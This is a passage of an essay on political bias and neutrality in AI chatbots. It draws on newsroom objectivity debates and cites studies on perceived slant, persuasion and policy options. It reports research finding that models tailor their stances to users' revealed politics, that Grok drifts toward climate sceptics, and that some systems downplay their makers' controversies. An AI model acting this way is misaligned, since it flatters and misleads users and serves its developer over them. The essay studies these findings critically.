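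OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers about things like homework and recipes, which are what most people ask about. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1 percent of political answers could be biased. To show whether the rate of bias in political conversations is low, OpenAI would need to report it separately.

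### Asking Democrats and Republicans

Both companies wrote their own definitions of bias and use models to judge models against them. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public instead, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans, who judged which way each answer leaned and how strongly.

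For 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats saw one too, so partisan grievance is unlikely to explain the result. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, where they saw the least. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant and thought more highly of the answers.

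These are good reasons for developers to look again at how their models write about politics, but they don't show that the answers were wrong. If the evidence on a question favours what Democrats or Republicans believe, a correct answer will seem to lean toward that party, even to its own supporters. Lowery's objection to judging journalism by how an audience perceives it applies here with little change.

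Earlier studies often gave models political questionnaires written for people and used the answers to place the models on a left-right scale. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that the results depended heavily on the format. Models answered differently when they could reply freely than when they had to choose "agree" or "disagree", and small changes in wording also mattered. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so tests with open-ended answers are better evidence of what users see.

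### Equal treatment and truth

A model can treat two sides equally and still mislead people. Suppose a test of even-handedness asks for one essay arguing that Joe Biden won the 2020 election and another arguing that Donald Trump did. Two equally long, confident and well-organised essays would earn a perfect mark, even though the one for Trump would be false. A model that wrote a strong essay for Biden and explained why it couldn't honestly write one for Trump would lose marks.

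Anthropic avoids most cases like this by choosing topics on which both sides have a serious argument. But someone at Anthropic has to decide which topics qualify before the test starts, as Lowery complained that editors do, and the score doesn't measure whether that choice was right. If the list left out a question that should be open, no model would lose a point for treating it as closed.

A model that always wrote "officer-involved shooting" could also pass despite the slanted wording, because the phrase would appear in both essays of a pair. OpenAI's test has trouble with thick terms such as "racist", because the grader is looking for political opinions and has to decide whether the word expresses one. If the grader decides it does, a model that correctly applies the AP's definition to the "go back" tweets will look biased.

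Researchers could better test a chatbot for bias by checking whether its mistakes mostly favour one side, as Lippmann and Merz did with the *Times*. They would need to ask it several hundred factual questions with well-documented answers, half of them unwelcome to Democrats and half to Republicans, and count the errors in each direction. If the errors came only from gaps in the model's knowledge, there would be about as many on each side.

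Such a count can't settle whether abortion is wrong, because there is no documented answer to compare with the model's. But a tester can still check whether a model applies one standard to everybody. The tester could take the "go back" tweets, swap in a Democratic president and four white Republicans whose families came from Europe, and ask the model whether each version meets the AP's definition of racism. The right answers might differ because the history of the taunt differs, but the model should be able to give that reason, and it should give the same reason when the parties are reversed.

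## Whether the newsroom arguments apply to AI models

When the *Times* published Tom Cotton's op-ed, everyone saw the same text and could argue about it together. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually in private, and can adapt it to what the user has already revealed. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, treats a newspaper's editorial policy as the limiting case of a chatbot's, where the text doesn't depend on who is reading.

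Timoneda, a political scientist, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems to find out how much the user's identity matters. In most of them, the scripted users differed only in the political views they revealed while chatting. Each user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers. A reply that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

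OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position on abortion. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position all 900 times.

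If a newspaper printed one editorial on abortion for Democrats and a milder one for Republicans, somebody would soon compare them. Chatbot users can't easily compare the answers they each get, and this difference affects nearly every argument journalists had about objectivity.

### The view behind a neutral answer

Lowery argued that a neutral tone hides the choices journalists make before they write anything. A chatbot's developer makes similar choices when it selects the training text and pays people to rank several answers to the same prompt. It then trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Lowery's editors wrote for an imagined white reader, but the raters are real people, so a company could at least find out who they are and how they vote.

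In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that a position halfway between left and right is still a position, and that staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. They don't conclude that developers should give up on neutrality, because an answer can be more or less neutral. News stories also vary in how slanted they are, even if they all have a hidden viewpoint.

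Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, looked for such a viewpoint by asking 7,434 Americans to rate chatbot answers on 20 issues, including gun control and school vouchers. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. Liberals rated the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama higher than conservatives did. GPT had the widest gap, with average approval of 0.72 from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok scored about 0.6 with both.

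Researchers can examine a model's default view more easily than an editor's, because they can ask it the same question fifty times posing as a liberal and fifty times posing as a conservative. Timoneda also asked a harmless question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems shifted their answers towards the user's taste, so an inability to agree with people can't explain their caution about abortion.

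Lowery's remedy, a more varied staff, is harder to apply to a chatbot. A newsroom publishes each reporter's work, but an AI company usually trains one model on the combined preferences of its raters. An opinion that only four of forty raters hold may disappear from the model's answers.

### Euphemism and selective silence

The argument against euphemism applies to chatbots almost unchanged, since "officer-involved shooting" hides who fired whether a reporter or a model writes it. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses language models as judges to flag four such faults: treating one position as the only defensible one, framing the issue in loaded terms, leaving out one side's facts, and making moral judgments that go beyond the evidence. Lowery would welcome the tests for loaded framing and omitted facts, but the test for moral judgments could count against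 an answer that followed his advice.

*NewsBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems report the news, also tests for selective refusals and for a heavier burden of proof on one side. Refusals matter more in private conversations. Gemma nearly always stated the scientific consensus on climate change to users who accepted the evidence, but it took a position only a little more than half the time with sceptical users, who were the most likely to be wrong.

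Grok misled sceptics more directly. Its answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when users had revealed nothing about themselves, but 6.8 when users were strongly sceptical. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. The other four systems did not shift towards sceptics' views. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of three other models retreated into false balance when users doubted the science, and that one, Llama, asserted the consensus about three times as often. Developers can evidently prevent this kind of tailoring.

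Outsiders also have a much harder time finding out how often a chatbot uses a euphemism. HuffPost could count "officer-involved" in 136,000 published articles, but only the company that runs a chatbot can search its users' private conversations.

### Whether showing the evidence is enough

Defenders of objectivity care more about how a reporter worked than about what she believes. A chatbot can't do much of a reporter's work. For example, it can't spend days in a refugee camp checking a story, as Hannah Beech did. But it can choose good sources, apply the same standard to both sides, admit uncertainty and show users the evidence.

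*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one attempt to turn newsroom rules into a test for models. Senior experts wrote separate standards of neutrality for factual questions, requests to argue one side, loaded questions, questions about what someone should do, and open-ended ones. The distinctions are sensible, since a one-sided answer suits a student who asks for a debating speech but not someone who asks the factual question of whether California's governor invited the troops in 1992.

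Editors publish evidence partly so that readers can check the conclusion. Experiments on persuasion suggest that people do little of this checking during a chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a model or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

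The models moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters had researched the issues for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

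Much of the models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether the partner had done so.

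In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. The training and prompts that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

This is a problem for anyone who wants chatbots to rely on method and evidence, because an answer with 37 factual claims looks more rigorous than one with three. A developer who wants users to check the evidence should probably have the model make fewer claims and link each one to a source. But leaving out the reasons doesn't solve the problem either. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the chatbot's advice swayed people who were considering whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it gave no argument.

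### How far a model's opinions move people

In the Hackenburg experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade people. A chatbot that gives its opinion once, when asked, would presumably have much less effect. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

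Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's money among four services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.

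GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the researchers had told it which political side to favor. But the participants thought they were getting ordinary help, and those who noticed the slant were no less affected. Even the neutral version moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction on some unfamiliar topics.

Lowery suggested that news organisations declare their values so that readers can take them into account. This experiment casts some doubt on whether that would work for chatbots, though the people who noticed the slant may have differed from the others in other ways. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, reports that telling people beforehand that a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive. A clear warning at the start may work better than leaving users to notice the slant.

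In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which concerned defence spending, people with strong opinions were more likely to resist the chatbot or become more certain of their original view.

Changing someone's mind isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes users who adopt a model's values from users who think about its argument and come to hold the new view as their own. Someone might change his mind about Trump's tweets because he learned that three of the four congresswomen were born in the United States, or because the chatbot sounded certain. He has learned something only in the first case, but an experiment that just measures agreement before and after would count both as persuasion.

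A lasting shift of two points is small for any one person. It matters more if a single model gives millions of users the same opinion, because their views all shift in the same direction. Newspaper columnists disagree with one another, so their effects on the public partly cancel out. This difference is the best reason to ask more restraint of ChatGPT than of a columnist like Michelle Goldberg.

### The company behind the answer

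Critics of moral clarity warned that it would bring the politics of a newspaper's staff and owner into its reporting. AI companies can also let their own politics into a model's answers, and users are less likely to notice. Timoneda compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it tended to agree with users on both sides. Its answers averaged 9.2 out of 10 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones, with higher scores being more liberal. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, but its answers to strongly liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

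Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change. If refusals count as 5, the two versions averaged 5.1 and 4.7, so a single score for political bias would barely have shown the change. If a newspaper changed its position on abortion this much in five months, its readers would quickly complain.

Companies have interests to protect as well as opinions. Finke and Casper (2026) found in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down their creators' controversies. A newspaper can do this too, but its rivals can read it and point out what it left out.

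A company whose model refuses to take stances still has influence. Hackenburg and his co-authors point out that the firms behind persuasive models could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A model that writes worse letters against a new prison than for it puts the prison's opponents at a disadvantage, even if the model never gives an opinion.

The old business case for impartiality only partly protects users. As Timoneda explains, a user can embarrass the company by quoting a partisan answer, but can't see when other users are treated differently. Commercial pressure therefore encourages companies to make each answer sound neutral, but does much less to make them treat everyone the same.

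### One observer or many

Lowery compared good coverage to a mosaic, with each journalist supplying some of the tiles. Using several chatbots may not produce such a mosaic, since their answers can be much alike. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that individual models give repetitive answers and that different models give similar ones. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that people absorb this sameness into their own language and reasoning.

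The six systems in Timoneda's results had very different policies on abortion, but companies can set different rules about taking sides while their models draw on much the same arguments. Researchers would need to check whether chatbots make different mistakes to know whether they could correct one another.

The first paper by Fisher and colleagues discussed above, on approximating neutrality, includes eight techniques. Developers can have a model refuse a question, sidestep it by saying something related, give every reasonable view, or label an answer as biased. A company can treat all users alike, match each user's own bias, or publish its system's leanings. The eighth technique, "neutrality through diversity", depends on a market of models with different leanings, like the papers on a newsstand.

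A diverse market helps only if people know which way each model leans, so Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" with that information. They acknowledge that people prefer models that reinforce their views. Someone who chose a chatbot for that reason would see only one of the available political perspectives, as readers of nineteenth-century party papers did.

Stray and colleagues would prefer to have some AI models that both sides trust. They define the most neutral answer to a question about values by each side's average approval of it. They first rule out any answer if another would raise one side's average approval without lowering the other's. Of the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest difference between the two averages.

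A balanced answer, with a paragraph for each side, met this definition on 60 percent of the issues. It scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, compared with about 0.75 for answers that took the rater's side. The average loss was small, but the loss was 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on defunding the police. The researchers attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

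Approval is a reasonable goal when people disagree about values, but it doesn't show that an answer is true. Stray and colleagues therefore left out purely factual disputes.

Other researchers want models to reflect a range of values, a goal they call pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three versions. "Overton pluralism", named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable, means giving every reasonable view in one answer. A "steerable" model adopts the perspective of a particular group or culture. A "distributional" model gives answers in roughly the proportions found in a population.

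A distributional model would be odd for an individual to use. If it had matched the Morning Consult poll taken just before Cotton's op-ed appeared, it would have answered yes to 58 of every 100 users who asked whether to use the military, and no to 30. Its answers together would have reflected public opinion accurately, but each user would have received only the equivalent of one stranger's opinion.

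*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers must also decide whose judgments set the standard. Black Americans were much more opposed to using troops than Americans overall, so a model matched to their views would have answered no far more often than one matched to the views of all Americans. NPR's staff faced the same problem when a colleague asked which audience they meant.

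*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that Overton pluralism leaves open what counts as reasonable, and to whom. The paper proposes attaching each view to a social role instead of presenting anonymous alternatives. An answer about sending in troops might explain what a governor, a shop owner and a marcher each had at stake. This would make the disagreement easier to understand, but it could lead users to assume that all shop owners wanted troops.

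*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues against giving everyone a single chatbot that seems neutral, partly because people think a chatbot is less biased than a human and so resist its arguments less. That trust may also have a benefit, since there is early evidence that hearing the other side's views from a chatbot can reduce hostility towards that side.

Fewer people argue that a general-purpose chatbot should openly take stances. xAI came closest when it told Grok to give its own reasoned view. Fisher and colleagues mention two arguments for taking stances: some people prefer a model with political opinions, and neutrality can look like censorship. One participant in Stray's study praised Grok for answering a question on gun control "without trying to sugar-coat it". Stray and his co-authors accept that there is a good case for AI designed for activism, as long as widely trusted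 models exist too.

### Three questions under four policies

A developer could choose among four policies that correspond roughly to positions in the newsroom debate. Under equal sides, the model gives each position the same space. Under moral clarity, it gives a verdict in its own voice whenever the developer thinks the answer is clear. Under method with evidence, it states the facts and the standard it is applying, and concludes only what they support. Under reticence, it gives the facts and arguments but withholds its opinion where reasonable people disagree.

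The table shows how each policy might handle three questions. The answers are invented.

| Question | Equal sides | Moral clarity | Method with evidence | Reticence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the Atlantic slave trade wrong? | Abolitionists condemned it; defenders called it lawful and profitable. | Yes. | Yes. Traders bought and sold human beings by force, and no profit could justify that. | Yes. No reasonable view defends it. |
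| Were Trump's "go back" tweets racist? | Democrats said so; Trump denied it. | Yes. | Yes on the AP's definition, because he treated native-born citizens as foreigners; no on Brit Hume's narrower one. | The facts and both definitions, without a verdict. |
| Should the government use troops against riots? | The case for and the case against, at equal length. | Yes or no, depending on the developer. | The law, the past cases and the likely risks, then what the answer depends on. | The same facts and arguments, without an opinion. |

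On the slave trade, only the policy of presenting equal sides gives a bad answer. It treats a settled moral question as open, and a child using it for homework could conclude that historians are still weighing the trade's profits against its harms. Some older models came close to this policy. Fisher, Appel and their colleagues asked several models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 69 percent of the time, while GPT-4o answered about two-thirds of the same questions directly. Newer models seem firmer on similar questions. In Timoneda's experiment all six systems condemned Nazism, even to users who sympathised with it.

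The other three policies lead to the same answer, but method does so only with an added moral premise. Records of how many people died on the ships don't prove that the slave trade was wrong unless we also accept that people aren't property. Someone at the company has to decide that this premise is settled, and reticence requires the same decision. The decision has almost no downside here because hardly anyone disagrees with the premise. Users who want to know how slave traders defended themselves can still ask, and the model should tell them.

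The policies differ most over the tweets. A model following the equal-sides policy describes a quarrel between the parties and leaves out where the congresswomen were born. A model following the moral-clarity policy gives the verdict that the AP's definition supports, but may lose the trust of a user who shares Hume's definition.

The model's best policy for this question is to show its method, because a user can then see which facts and which definition lead to the word "racist" and can object to either. The answer is longer, though, and if the user asks which definition is right, the model must take a side or say that the evidence doesn't decide it. A reticent model gives nearly the same information without applying a definition, and has the same drawback as a news report that leaves out the label.

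The drawbacks of moral clarity are greatest on the question about troops. Cotton was as sure of his position as his critics were of theirs, so the model's answer would depend on which side its developer agreed with. That answer would also reach many people at once. In June 2020, public opinion on using the military was shifting within days, and a popular chatbot that gave everyone the same yes or no could have become part of the political fight.

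The equal-sides approach works better here because people on both sides have serious reasons, but it can still repeat bad claims. A model that summarised Cotton's op-ed in one paragraph and his critics' replies in another might pass on his unsupported claim about antifa and his incomplete account of 1992. The method and reticence approaches both require the model to correct these points, so they would produce nearly identical answers until the user asked what the model itself would do.

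At that point a model following method could say what its conclusion would depend on, such as whether the local police had lost control and whether the governor objected. A reticent model would decline to choose. That will annoy some users, but they would still have the facts and could decide for themselves. The developer would still have to make sure the model declined for everyone, whether the user had just described their looted shop or had just come home from a march.
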